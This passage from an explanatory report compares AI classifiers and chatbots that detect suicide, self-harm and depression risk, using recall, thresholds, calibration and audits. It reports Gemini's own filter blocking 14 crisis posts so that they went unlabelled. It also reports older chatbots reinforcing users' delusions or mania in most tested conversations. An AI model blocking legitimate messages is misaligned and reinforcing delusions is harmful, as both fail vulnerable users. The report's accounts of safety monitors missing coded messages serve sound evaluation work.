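Comparing MindGuard 8B with Qwen3Guard 8B gives the best estimate of the extra training's effect. MindGuard raised about 80% fewer false alarms at the same recall. Part of that difference may arise because Qwen3Guard could not take written descriptions of the new categories. Llama Guard 3, Meta's general filter, received descriptions and examples in its prompt and came much closer to MindGuard's performance. This again suggests that a prompt can provide some of the benefit of training.

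The 898 false alarms probably make the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight filter from OpenAI, look worse than it is. It may have rated a few unsafe messages as very likely safe, so that reaching 90% recall meant flagging nearly everything else. At its own threshold, it would miss more cases but raise far fewer false alarms.

With only 42 unsafe messages, one or two can shift these rates noticeably. About half were about harming other people, which leaves roughly 20 about self-harm or suicide. Sword Health, like Verily, tested its own product, but it released the models and the test data, so others can repeat the comparison.

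A small classifier can also be combined with a prompted model. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, also from Sword Health, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) used a small classifier to flag messages and a prompted reasoning model to check each flag. They tested this on a different selection of messages from the NVIDIA dataset that Nelson and colleagues had used. According to their supplement, the check raised specificity from 0.900 to 0.984, removing more than four in five false alarms, and lowered recall only from 0.888 to 0.877. Because the reasoning model checked only flagged messages, it could not catch any crisis that the classifier had missed.

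The combined system did less well at spotting the right moment in simulated conversations. Psychologists judged 264 of 400 conversations to contain a risk. The system flagged 92% of these at some point and missed about 21, with a specificity of 0.85, but it recognised only 57% of the individual risky messages. In 55 of the 264 conversations, it reacted at least two turns later than the psychologists would have. The psychologists also often disagreed about the exact turn, which partly explains the 57% figure.

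### When training or rewording lowers recall

Fine-tuning a model to detect crises does not always reduce missed cases. For *CRADLE Bench*, Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025) had mental-health professionals label 600 Reddit posts for seven kinds of crisis, including active and passive suicidal thoughts, self-harm and domestic violence. The researchers fine-tuned three open-weight models, with 14, 70 and 72 billion parameters, on about 4,200 posts labelled by a majority vote of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

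The fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B got every label right on 77.8% of posts, up from 72.8%, but its recall, averaged so that each label counted equally, fell from 0.740 to 0.706. Recall fell by about as much for the 72-billion-parameter model and rose by two percentage points for the smallest. Byun and colleagues attribute the decline to the models becoming more cautious and to too few examples of rare crises. The encoders seem to have had a similar problem with severe cases in simulated support conversations.

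The prompted commercial models had much higher average recall, at 0.803 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.885 for GPT-5 and 0.906 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are probably a little too high. An expert rechecked the reference labels on 131 posts where they differed from GPT's and Claude's answers, so any corrections were likely to favour those models. Gemini's score also excludes 14 posts that its own content filter blocked. A crisis service would need a plan for blocked messages, since they get no label.

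A prompt can be as hard to get right as a training set. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, prompted Llama 3.3 70B to answer 16 factual questions about a conversation, replaced one of the answers with an exact text search for crisis phone numbers, and then applied rules that two clinical psychology trainees had finalised. The researchers later revised the rules and reworded the prompt, partly to narrow the definition of acute distress. They checked the crisis signal against the trainees' labels on 94 messages, and the published rates imply these counts:

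| | Crises missed (of 18) | False alarms (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the revision | 1 | 55 |
| After the revision | 3 | 30 |

The revision removed nearly half of the false alarms but also two of the correct flags. The revised filter still wrongly flagged 39% of the messages that did not call for crisis resources. Clinical expertise in the prompt therefore doesn't guarantee results close to the Verily filter's, particularly on messages more ambiguous than a request for an appointment.

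### How well general models sort six kinds of crisis

Detecting a crisis is difficult partly because experts disagree about what counts as one. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) asked four people with professional or personal experience of mental illness to label 206 messages from public datasets. The labels were suicidal ideation, self-harm, anxiety crisis, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, risk-taking behaviour, and no crisis. Three general-purpose models labelled the same messages from written definitions and examples.

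The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, matched an expert's label 73.6% of the time on average. Its kappa of 0.645 implies that about 26% agreement would be expected by chance. The newer GPT-5 nano, from August 2025, had a kappa of 0.631, and Llama 4 Scout had 0.581. The experts' average agreement with one another was lower, at 0.553.

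A model whose answers fall between the experts' positions can agree with each expert more than the experts agree with each other, so this result doesn't mean that the models were better than the experts. It does suggest that a crisis filter with nearly perfect scores either was tested on easy messages or learned one particular definition of a crisis.

Most of the disagreement was about whether there was a crisis. When one expert labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another called it no crisis half the time. Between an expert and GPT-4o mini, the figure was 42%. For risk-taking behaviour, this kind of disagreement was more common between GPT-4o mini and the experts (52%) than among the experts themselves (36%). Confusion involving the other categories, including suicidal ideation and self-harm, was rare. The paper does not report recall, so the number of missed cases can't be calculated from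 these results.

### How newer chatbots respond to a crisis

Chatbots can also respond well to a crisis without a separate filter. In August 2026 Transluce, an AI research organisation, published an evaluation of 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. Transluce ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 157 invented users, many of them difficult cases involving suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges scored the replies for 14 behaviours that more than 30 clinical experts helped define.

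The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they directed people to human support more often. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Their remaining problems were mostly in less obvious situations, such as when a user asked for help with a story that seemed to be about the user's own suicide.

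Transluce measured how chatbots responded, not whether they detected risk, so its results do not give any model's recall as a screener. A chatbot can reply kindly to a suicidal person without recognising the danger, and it can also reply badly after recognising it. The improvement is encouraging for people who use these chatbots, but a company that needs to alert a human reviewer must still know which conversations to flag. Transluce also found that, apart from showing banners with crisis resources, the consumer apps were generally no safer than the same companies' models accessed directly by developers.

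## A deployed mental-health chatbot: what its classifier missed

In live use, nobody knows which users are at risk, so a message that a crisis filter misses looks like any other message. Ash, a mental-health chatbot, is one of the few products with a published count of missed cases from real conversations. Its maker, Slingshot AI, presents it as an app for daily struggles such as stress and relationships and tells users that it isn't built for crises, but some users still write to it about suicide and self-harm.

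In January 2026, the company's researchers published an audit of 20,000 conversations, which they have since revised. Clinicians confirmed 80 conversations in which the user was at risk and Ash's safety classifier had not flagged it, although the chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. The classifier caught at most about 85% of the at-risk conversations the audit could detect, and its true recall may be much lower.

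### A small model followed by a larger one

Ash has two systems that respond to risk. The first is the chatbot's own language model, which the company trained on psychotherapy data and experts' annotations. It can suggest a crisis line in its replies. The second is a safety classifier that monitors what the user types, independently of the chatbot. When the classifier confirms a risk, the app shows its crisis banner and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns. Anthropic also uses a small classifier to scan live conversations on Claude.ai for suicide and self-harm risk.

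Ash's classifier works in two steps, and the first uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, much like the summary that RoBERTa computes before its classification head. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, even if they have no words in common. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine:

similarity = (a·b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a·b is the sum of the item-by-item products of the two lists, and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared items. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. If a known crisis message has the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0), a new message at (0.8, 0.6, 0) has a similarity of 0.96 to it, while one at (0, 0.28, 0.96) has a similarity of 0.22. A classifier can compare new messages with labelled examples in this way, or a logistic regression can learn which combinations of numbers indicate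 risk. Both methods need little enough computation to run on every message.

The company tuned this first step for high recall. A slower language model then checks each flagged message and discards the false alarms. If the embedding model caught 95% of cases and the language model kept 90% of those, the two steps together would catch 85.5% of cases. The audit's totals cover both steps together, so the language model may have wrongly discarded some of the missed cases.

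An embedding of a single message also can't capture what the user said earlier. One user explained a private code to Ash, in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but the chatbot recognised the meaning and offered crisis resources.

### How the audit looked for misses

The researchers randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A general-purpose language model, which they call the judge, assessed each conversation for suicide and self-harm risk. Its prompt contained the full session, background on the user and long instructions on how to tell suicidal thoughts from ordinary distress. The judge therefore had far more context than a classifier processing messages as they arrive,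 so the audit isn't a fair comparison of a large model and a small one.

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the researchers ran the judge four times per conversation. In September, they counted a conversation as flagged if any of the four runs flagged it. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so in December the researchers required flags from at least three runs.

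Suppose the classifier runs four times on each conversation, and each run independently has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless conversation and a 70% chance of flagging a risky but ambiguous one. Requiring one flag would catch 99% of the ambiguous cases but also flag 19% of the harmless conversations. Requiring three would flag about one harmless conversation in 2,000 but catch 65% of the ambiguous cases.

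If the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had not, two psychologists read it and a third settled any disagreement. The process gave these results:

| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
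| Confirmed as at risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Highest possible recall | 87% | 82% | 85% |

Under the stricter rule, clinicians read three quarters fewer conversations, but the number of misses they confirmed fell by less than a quarter. They confirmed misses in 16% of the conversations they read in September and 51% in December.

The judge's prompt includes the statement that the classifier had not flagged the session, but the researchers ran the judge on all the conversations, including those the classifier had flagged. That could have made the judge less likely to flag them. The prompt also excludes some cases that another clinician might count, such as self-harm urges that the user is resisting with coping strategies.

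### Why 85% is an upper bound

MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) reports the same totals of 800 flagged conversations, 456 caught by the classifier and 80 confirmed misses. If all 456 were true cases, the classifier's recall among the flagged conversations was:

456 / (456 + 80) = 85%

But clinicians did not review those 456 in the main audit. They rejected 264 of the 344 conversations that only the judge had flagged, so some of the 456 were probably false alarms too, although agreement between two systems makes a flag more credible. If only half of the 456 were true cases, recall would be 228 out of 308, or 74%.

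The calculation also leaves out any at-risk conversations that neither system flagged, which would lower the classifier's recall further. But the classifier may have caught some cases that the judge missed, which would raise its recall. The 85% is therefore a strict upper bound only for the conversations that the judge flagged.

The chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 cases that the independent classifier missed (96%, with a 95% interval of 90% to 99%). In the other three, which concerned self-harm without suicidal intent, neither the classifier nor the chatbot provided crisis help.

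The researchers report this as a failure rate of 3 in 800, or 0.38%. The 800 conversations include 264 that clinicians judged not to be at risk and 456 in which the classifier had already reacted. Among the confirmed misses, where the chatbot was the only remaining protection, the rate was 3 in 80, or 3.8%. Both figures are correct, but the second better measures how well the chatbot backs up the classifier.

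The company had a strong commercial interest in the result. Four of the paper's authors are its employees, and it helped fund another author's research. Investors had put $93 million into the company by July 2025, according to Tech Brew's *This well-funded chatbot wants to be your therapist* (2025). The researchers keep the conversations private to protect users, so outsiders can't check the labels. Still, they published enough detail for readers to see the classifier's misses, which most companies have not done.

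### Finding the misses that neither system flagged

If both the classifier and the judge miss the risk in a conversation, the main audit counts that conversation as harmless, so the audit has the same blind spot as the Oxford study of psychiatric notes. This could happen quite often, because two systems that look for signs of risk in text may miss the same vague hints.

The researchers therefore drew 600 conversations at random from the full 20,000 and had clinicians read them all without knowing how the judge or the classifier had labeled them. The clinicians found six at-risk conversations. The judge, using December's stricter rule, had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594.

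The judge's precision was 6 in 11, or 55%, and its measured recall was 100%. With only six cases, however, the 95% interval for recall runs from 54% to 100%. The lower end is the true recall at which the judge would have a 2.5% chance of finding all six cases (0.54⁶ ≈ 0.025).

These figures describe the judge, but the sample can also be used to roughly estimate the classifier's recall. Six of the 600 sampled conversations were at risk, or 1%, which suggests about 200 in the audit's 20,000. If the classifier missed 80 of those, its recall was about 60%.

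This estimate is very uncertain because the interval for the 1% runs from about 0.5% to 2.2%, or roughly 90 to 430 at-risk conversations. But even with 430, recall would be about 81%. Reaching the upper bound of 85% would require 536, or 2.7% of the total. If clinicians applied the same standard in both reviews, as the researchers say they did, the classifier's recall was probably below 85%.

The random sample also has gaps. People who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who don't. The researchers also required at least three messages per session, so the audit excludes anyone who wrote once, read the reply and left, as some people in a crisis may do.

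### The rule of three

The chatbot had offered crisis resources in all six at-risk conversations, so the sample contained no complete failures. Finding none in 600 doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If a share p of all conversations are failures, the chance of finding none among n random ones is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest plausible p is the one that makes this chance 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, this p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 600 conversations it gives 0.5%, the limit the researchers report.

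The 0.5% limit is a share of all conversations, only about 1% of which involved any risk. In 20,000 conversations, a 0.5% failure rate would still leave 100 people at risk without crisis resources. The limit is much weaker when calculated from only the six at-risk conversations. The rule of three is inaccurate for so few cases, but solving (1 − p)⁶ = 0.05 directly gives 39%. The sample alone can't rule out that the chatbot fails more than a third of the people who need help, although the 77 successes among the 80 missed cases make that less likely.

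Measuring the classifier's recall to within five percentage points would require far more reading. If recall is 85%, the standard approximation for a 95% confidence interval gives a required sample of 196 true cases. At one case per 100 conversations, clinicians would have to read about 19,600 randomly chosen conversations, nearly as many as in the entire audit. If recall is closer to 60%, they would need 369 cases and about 37,000 conversations.

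A company could reduce the work by having clinicians read all the flagged conversations and a random sample of the unflagged ones. If they found no cases in 6,000 unflagged conversations, the rule of three would put the rate of missed cases among unflagged conversations below 0.05%, or about 10 in 20,000. This would still be a lot of reading, but it would directly check the data that the main audit could not cover. No similar audit seems to be public for the strongest chatbots of late 2026.

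### A service where people read every message

Misses are easier to count when staff have to read every message anyway. In *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023) tested a much simpler system at Cerebral, an American online mental-health provider. Patients could message their clinicians, and a few messages were about suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence or thoughts of killing someone.

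The system first searched each message for terms on a list. A logistic regression then estimated the probability that each matching message was a crisis, and the system alerted specialists if that probability was above 1%. Staff read the remaining messages as part of their normal work, so a crisis the system missed could still get a response, but a slower one.

In October 2022, patients sent 102,471 messages, of which about one in 190 was a crisis. The term list passed on 9,795 messages, including 529 crises. The published rates imply that the regression found about 516 of these and raised about 270 false alarms, so roughly two thirds of its alerts were correct. Specialists typically dealt with a flagged message within 8 to 13 minutes of the patient sending it, compared with an average of more than nine hours before the company introduced the system.

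The main uncertainty is how many crises the term list missed. A table in the paper shows 28 among the messages that the list filtered out, but the text describes only four. The whole system's recall was about 97% if the list missed four and about 93% if it missed 28. The regression's performance is the same in both cases.

The system also performed much better in live use than in an earlier test. It correctly cleared 97% of the live non-crisis messages that reached the regression, compared with only 12% of non-crisis messages in the test. Swaminathan and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the test messages, which were selected from the week before a known crisis and were often hard to tell from the crisis itself. Most messages in live use were much more routine.

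### Passing on the uncertain cases

In both Ash and Cerebral, the second step checks only what the first has flagged. Another arrangement uses a small model to classify the clearly risky and clearly harmless cases and sends the uncertain ones to a larger model. A message that the small model rates as probably harmless can then be checked again.

*Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* tested this with Reddit posts, half of them from a suicide forum. A fine-tuned BERT alone classified the short posts it was confident about, which were about two thirds of the total. The rest went to a language model with three prompts, one written to be highly sensitive, one sceptical and one balanced. The language model's three answers and BERT's own counted as equal votes, with BERT breaking ties.

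If the published scores cover the whole test set of about 23,200 posts, they imply these approximate counts:

| | Missed suicidal posts (of 11,600) | False alarms (of 11,600 other posts) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 380 | 215 |
| BERT, then prompted language models | 150 | 420 |
| BERT, then trained classifiers | 220 | 245 |

In the last version, a language model extracted features such as suicidal intent, a plan or a farewell, and simpler trained classifiers used these features to vote alongside BERT. This avoided about 160 of BERT's misses and added only about 30 false alarms. The version with prompted models avoided another 70 or so misses but added about 175 false alarms. That trade-off would be much worse in a service where only 1% of messages indicated risk than it appears in this balanced dataset.

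The researchers also tested the system on 1,605 artificial posts that hinted at suicide without mentioning it directly. BERT alone found 88% of them, and the version with prompted models found 99.9%. But every post in this set was suicidal, so the test could not measure false alarms. All the posts also went to the second stage, which the researchers say was because they were implicit. In live use, such a post would reach the larger model only if the small model's confidence was low, so posts that the small model confidently misclassified would be missed.

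## Why similar models miss such different numbers of cases

On the Kent State interviews, Zhu and colleagues found that LLaMA-3-8B missed 6% of the depressed participants and GPT-4.1 Mini missed 72%, yet LLaMA was the worse screener. Recall depends both on how well a model distinguishes cases from non-cases and on how readily it labels someone a case. It is hard to make a model better at distinguishing cases, but a new threshold or a few extra lines in a prompt can change how readily it labels them. Differences in that readiness seem to explain much of the variation in missed cases between studies.

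### One model, many recall figures

Suppose a model scores ten people, four of whom are depressed. The depressed people score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. The other six score 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The number of missed cases depends on where the clinic puts the threshold:

| Threshold | Found (of 4) | False alarms (of 6) | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 | 0 | 25% | 0% |
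| 0.55 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 17% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 3 | 100% | 50% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) at every threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the model flags nobody, and ends at the top right, where it flags everybody. A model that flags people at random flags the same share of cases and non-cases, so its curve is a straight diagonal line. A useful model's curve lies above that line.

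The area under the curve is called the AUROC. In this example, there are 24 ways to pair a depressed person with one who isn't, and the depressed person has the higher score in 19 of them. The AUROC is therefore 19/24, or 0.79, and it doesn't depend on the threshold.

Youden's J describes a single point on the curve:

J = recall + specificity − 1 = recall − false-alarm rate

J is the height of the point above the diagonal. It is 0 for random flagging, however many people it flags, and 1 for a perfect screener. J equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so the two measures contain the same information. In the example, the middle threshold has the highest J, at 0.58.

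### The interview models on the same scale

The counts from the Kent State interviews give these results for depression:

| Model | Recall | False-alarm rate | J | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, prompted | 28% | 4% | 0.25 | 1.23 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, prompted | 94% | 90% | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| RoBERTa with LoRA (rank 32) | 79% | 38% | 0.40 | 1.09 |

LLaMA has 94% recall, but the 95% interval for its J is −0.02 to 0.10, so its results are barely distinguishable from flagging people at random. The vague prompt it was given may be part of the reason.

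RoBERTa has the highest J, but J still depends partly on the threshold. Every ROC curve meets the diagonal at both ends, so even an excellent model has a low J if it flags almost nobody. GPT-4.1 Mini, with a 4% false-alarm rate, is close to that end of its curve.

The last column of the table attempts to correct for this. It assumes that each model has a hidden score for each person, and that the scores of cases and non-cases form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, then measures how well the model separates the groups, wherever the threshold lies. Signal detection theory calls this distance d′ ("d-prime"):

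d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For GPT-4.1 Mini, d′ is −0.57 − (−1.80) = 1.23.

By this measure, GPT-4.1 Mini separates depressed people from the rest about as well as RoBERTa. If the assumption holds, GPT-4.1 Mini would find about 82% of the depressed participants at RoBERTa's false-alarm rate, compared with RoBERTa's 79%. Under the more pessimistic assumption that the extra flags are added at random, it would find 54%. GPT-4.1 Mini gave only yes-or-no answers, so it is impossible to tell which estimate is closer. RoBERTa's d′ is also uncertain by about 0.8 in either direction, because it is based on only 14 cases. Still, the results are compatible with the two models recognising depression about equally well and differing mainly in how readily they flag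 it.

The same calculation helps explain why RoBERTa's results vary with LoRA rank. Ranks 8 and 32 have almost the same d′, at 1.10 and 1.09, although rank 8 raised more false alarms. Rank 16 found only 4 of the 14 depressed people and has a d′ of 0.47, so its higher threshold may not be the only reason it missed so many. With so few cases, though, the drop in d′ could be due to chance.

GPT-4.1 Mini's written explanations are also consistent with a high threshold. In the follow-up study, Zhu and colleagues suggest that for PTSD the model seemed to require both symptoms and impaired functioning before answering yes.

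### Equal ranking of suicide risk in Korean patients

*Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide* (Lho, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared prompted models with small trained classifiers on texts by psychiatric patients in Seoul, aged 18 to 39, who had completed 50 unfinished sentences about themselves, their families and other people. The reference labels came from questionnaires. Of 882 patients with a suicidal-ideation score, 412 counted as high risk.

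The researchers told the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to act as an experienced psychiatrist and answer 1 for high risk or 0 for lower risk. For the small classifiers, they used an OpenAI embedding model to turn each text into 3,072 numbers, then trained several kinds of classifier on 80% of the patients and tested them on the rest. Both approaches worked best on the sentences about the patient's self-image.

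For suicide risk, GPT-4o had an area under the ROC curve of 0.731 (95% interval 0.704 to 0.762), and the best classifier, a small neural network, had 0.739 (0.665 to 0.807). For depression, the best classifier reached 0.841, while GPT-4o reached 0.754 with examples in its prompt.

These areas are not quite comparable. GPT-4o gave only yes-or-no answers, so its ROC curve is a single point joined by straight lines to the bottom-left and top-right corners, and the area under it equals the model's balanced accuracy. The classifiers gave graded scores, which produce a full curve and usually a larger area.

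The classifiers' large lead on depression nearly disappears in a comparison of the models' actual decisions. GPT-4o without examples was 81.4% accurate and the best classifier 82.2%, with macro F1 scores of 0.730 and 0.737. On suicide risk, GPT-4o was 73.4% accurate and the neural network 66.1%. The classifiers were tested on only a fifth of the patients, so small differences mean little, but their lead on depression may come mostly from the format of the answers.

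### A prompt can work as a threshold

Lho and colleagues also tested prompts that included four worked examples, two positive and two negative. They do not list recall and specificity in their main results, but the published areas and accuracies determine both to within about two percentage points. In this table, each cell shows the result without examples and then with them:

| Task and model | Recall | Specificity | d′ |
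|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, GPT-4o | 90% → 74% | 54% → 77% | 1.38 → 1.38 |
| Depression, GPT-3.5 | 63% → 85% | 83% → 55% | 1.30 → 1.15 |
| Suicide risk, GPT-4o | 69% → 75% | 78% → 69% | 1.24 → 1.19 |
| Suicide risk, GPT-3.5 | 35% → 76% | 92% → 64% | 1.04 → 1.09 |

On suicide risk, the examples cut GPT-3.5's missed cases from about 270 to 97 of 412. The researchers count this as better performance, and J rose from 0.27 to 0.41. But d′ hardly changed, which suggests that the examples mostly lowered the model's threshold for flagging risk.

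On depression, adding examples to the prompt made GPT-3.5 flag more people and GPT-4o flag fewer. GPT-4o missed about 80 of the 810 depressed patients without the examples and about 210 with them. A clinic that adds examples to a prompt has to measure recall again, because it can't predict whether the model will flag more people or fewer.

*Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (2025), a German study by Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, found the same kind of shift. It used 100 chat histories from krisenchat, a crisis service for people up to 25, all from girls and women aged 14 or older. Four trained counsellors rated each history on a 16-item scale of suicide risk factors. Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model from December 2023, rated the histories on the same scale. The researchers added up the ratings and sorted each person into one of four risk levels.

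For the lowest level, Mixtral had a recall of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.49 without examples. With examples, recall fell to 0.50 and specificity rose to 0.92. Balanced accuracy was 0.71 both times, and d′ barely changed (1.45 without examples, 1.41 with them), so the examples mainly moved the threshold.

These figures are easy to misread because "recall" here means recognising people at *low* risk. A specificity of 0.49 means that Mixtral, without examples, put 51% of the young people at moderate or higher risk into the low-risk group. With examples, it put only 8% of them there, but it also gave half of the truly low-risk people a higher rating. The prompt with examples therefore creates more unnecessary interventions, although Thomas and colleagues praise it for avoiding them. Its real benefit is that far fewer people at risk go unnoticed.

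Mixtral recognised 6% of the very high-risk group when given no examples and 31% when given some. The scoring system partly explains this low recall. A very high rating requires at least 12 points, and five of the risk factors, including a suicide plan, count for three points each. Without examples, Mixtral detected 4% of suicide plans, and each one it missed lowered the total score by three points. A model that applies a high threshold to each risk factor can therefore place almost nobody in the top group.

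Some errors came from faulty reasoning, which lowering a threshold does not fix. In one assessment, Mixtral wrote that a patient had confirmed a plan for suicide and then wrote that there was no explicit expression of current suicidal ideation.

Better prompts can also improve a model's ability to distinguish cases from non-cases. In *Detection of suicidality from medical text using privacy-preserving large language models*, researchers used an open-weight model to find mentions of suicidality in German psychiatric reports. Recall and specificity both rose as they added examples to the prompt, whereas moving a threshold alone cannot raise both.

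### How to move a trained model's threshold

A small fine-tuned model produces a score, so the most direct way to miss fewer cases is to lower the threshold. Researchers can also resample the training data, repeating cases or dropping some non-cases until the two groups are closer in size. Or they can use class weights, which make an error on a case count more in the loss.

In the simplest setting, all these methods do the same thing. Take a group of texts that look identical to the model, and let q be the share of them that are cases. If each case counts k times in training, through repetition or weighting, the score that minimises cross-entropy is:

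score = kq / (kq + 1 − q)

This exceeds 0.5 whenever q is greater than 1/(k + 1). Counting each case nine times and keeping the threshold at 0.5 therefore flags the same texts as ordinary training with a threshold of 0.1.

When 5% of texts are cases, balancing the classes requires k = 19, so the model flags any text with more than a 5% chance of being a case. In general, a model trained on balanced classes flags every text with above-average risk, which gives the highest possible J. Menta was trained with a special loss for a similar purpose.

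In practice, a large model can memorise the cases that upsampling repeats, which may be why the fine-tuned LLaMA did not have good recall on the Kent State interviews even with upsampling.

Kitchen and colleagues measured how much the training mix affects a model that predicts death by suicide. The model was a logistic regression on coded health records from Maryland, not a language model. The hospital data contained 1,944 people who had died by suicide and 847,716 living patients. They trained the model with different numbers of living patients per suicide, but always tested it on the full mix with a threshold of 0.5.

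| Living patients per suicide in training | Recall | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.1% | 1.4% | 0.897 |
| 2 | 71.1% | 2.2% | 0.903 |
| 5 | 57.1% | 4.5% | 0.910 |
| 10 | 47.8% | 7.6% | 0.912 |
| 436 (everyone) | 14.0% | 70.8% | 0.913 |

Recall fell from 79% for the first model to 14% for the last, while the AUROC barely changed. Applied to the whole hospital sample, the first model would find about 1,540 of the suicides and raise roughly 108,000 false alarms, while the last would find about 270 and raise about 110 false alarms. The recall figures alone could mislead a reader into thinking that the first model was far better at recognising risk.

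The formula above explains most of the difference in missed cases. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a real risk of about 1 in 437 if the model was trained on equal numbers of cases and non-cases, but 1 in 2 if it was trained on all patients. Very few patients have a risk that high.

Adding living patients to the training data raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.045 to 0.246, an improvement that changing the threshold cannot reproduce. Models trained on the larger sets were better at ranking the people with the highest scores. Training on one living patient per suicide also discards more than 99% of the available data about people who did not die. Both points favour training on everyone and then lowering the threshold, but Kitchen and colleagues did not test this combination because they kept the threshold at 0.5 throughout.

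### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often the outcome occurs. Among 200 people with a score of 0.10, about 20 should be cases. With a well-calibrated model, a clinic can choose a threshold based on risk, such as "see everyone with at least a 10% chance of depression", and estimate the workload in advance.

Balanced training ruins calibration because it inflates every score. If the weighting is known, a simple formula reverses it:

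probability = score / [score + k × (1 − score)]

With k = 19, a score of 0.9 becomes a probability of 32%, and a score of 0.5 becomes 5%. When the distortion has other causes, researchers can collect new labelled examples and fit a logistic regression with the model's score as its only input. This method, called Platt scaling, stretches or shifts the scores but normally keeps people in the same order from lowest to highest score.

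Recalibration does not change the ROC curve because it keeps the scores in the same order. It also can't make a poor model useful. A model that gives everyone a score equal to the prevalence is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5.

A model that is well calibrated in one setting can be poorly calibrated in another. If depression is half as common in the new clinic as in the original one, the model's scores will be too high, and a patient who scores at the 10% threshold will have less than a 10% chance of having depression.

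### Asking a general-purpose model for a probability

A prompted model can also give its risk estimate as a number. McCoy and Perlis (2025), in *Reasoning language models for more transparent prediction of suicide risk*, gave models the discharge notes of medical and surgical patients from two Massachusetts hospitals. About 2,000 of the patients later died by suicide or accident, and the researchers matched each of them with five similar patients who had not. They listed known risk and protective factors in the prompt and asked for the patient's "hazard" of suicide in the next 12 months, as a decimal between 0 and 1.

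The main model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, trained to reason step by step using DeepSeek's R1 and run on an Apple computer. Its c-statistic, a version of the AUROC for events that happen over time, was 0.64. The ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama had the same score, so step-by-step reasoning did not improve the ranking. GPT-4o had scored 0.67 in an earlier study of the same patients.

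The scores carried some information. In the quarter of patients with the highest scores, a tenth had died by suicide or accident within 401 days, compared with 1,710 days in the lowest quarter. But McCoy and Perlis conclude that neither model ranks patients well enough for clinical use. Matching made the task harder because the models could not use age, sex or general health to tell patients apart. A discharge note after surgery may also contain few clues to a death years later.

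A model can rank patients well by risk and still give inaccurate probabilities. The researchers describe GPT-4o's earlier predictions as well calibrated, but they report no calibration figure for the smaller model. One in six patients in their sample had died by suicide or accident, far more than in a real hospital, so scores that matched this sample would be much too high in practice. The prompt's sample answer contained a hazard of 0.4, which is also far above the one-year suicide risk of an ordinary surgical patient and may have raised the scores.

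Another way to get a score is to ask the same question many times and count the yes answers. This works only if the answers vary. Thomas and colleagues ran every question 30 times. Without examples in the prompt, Mixtral gave the same answer every time about who was at very high risk, even at the most random setting they tried, so requiring fewer yes answers would not have found any of the people it missed.

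### Do small models have an advantage here?

The argument for small fine-tuned models is that they output a score with an adjustable threshold. A clinic can choose a target recall, use labelled examples to set a threshold that reaches it, and keep the model unchanged for years. A small model has also learned from local patients how common the condition is and how they describe it.

Results from general medicine support this. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (2025) compared prompted GPT models with conventional machine-learning models trained on data from the same hospital. The trained models had much larger areas under the ROC curve on both datasets, and adding examples to the prompts did not close the gap. However, the GPT models were from an older generation, and the tasks were not specific to mental health.

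General-purpose models do better in some mental-health studies. On the primary care recordings from Seattle, GPT-OSS 120B was prompted for probabilities and ranked patients better than a fine-tuned ModernBERT. So the fine-tuned model's adjustable threshold is mostly an advantage over general-purpose models prompted for a yes or no, and asking for a probability instead removes much of that advantage.

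Setting a threshold also takes labelled cases, which most clinics lack. If a clinic picks the threshold that catches 13 of the 14 depressed people in its validation data, the 95% interval for recall runs from 69% to 99%, and the true figure is probably below the measured 93%. With several hundred cases, the problem mostly disappears. The clinic could then also use those cases to calibrate a general-purpose model's scores, as the Melbourne system for triage notes did in its third step.

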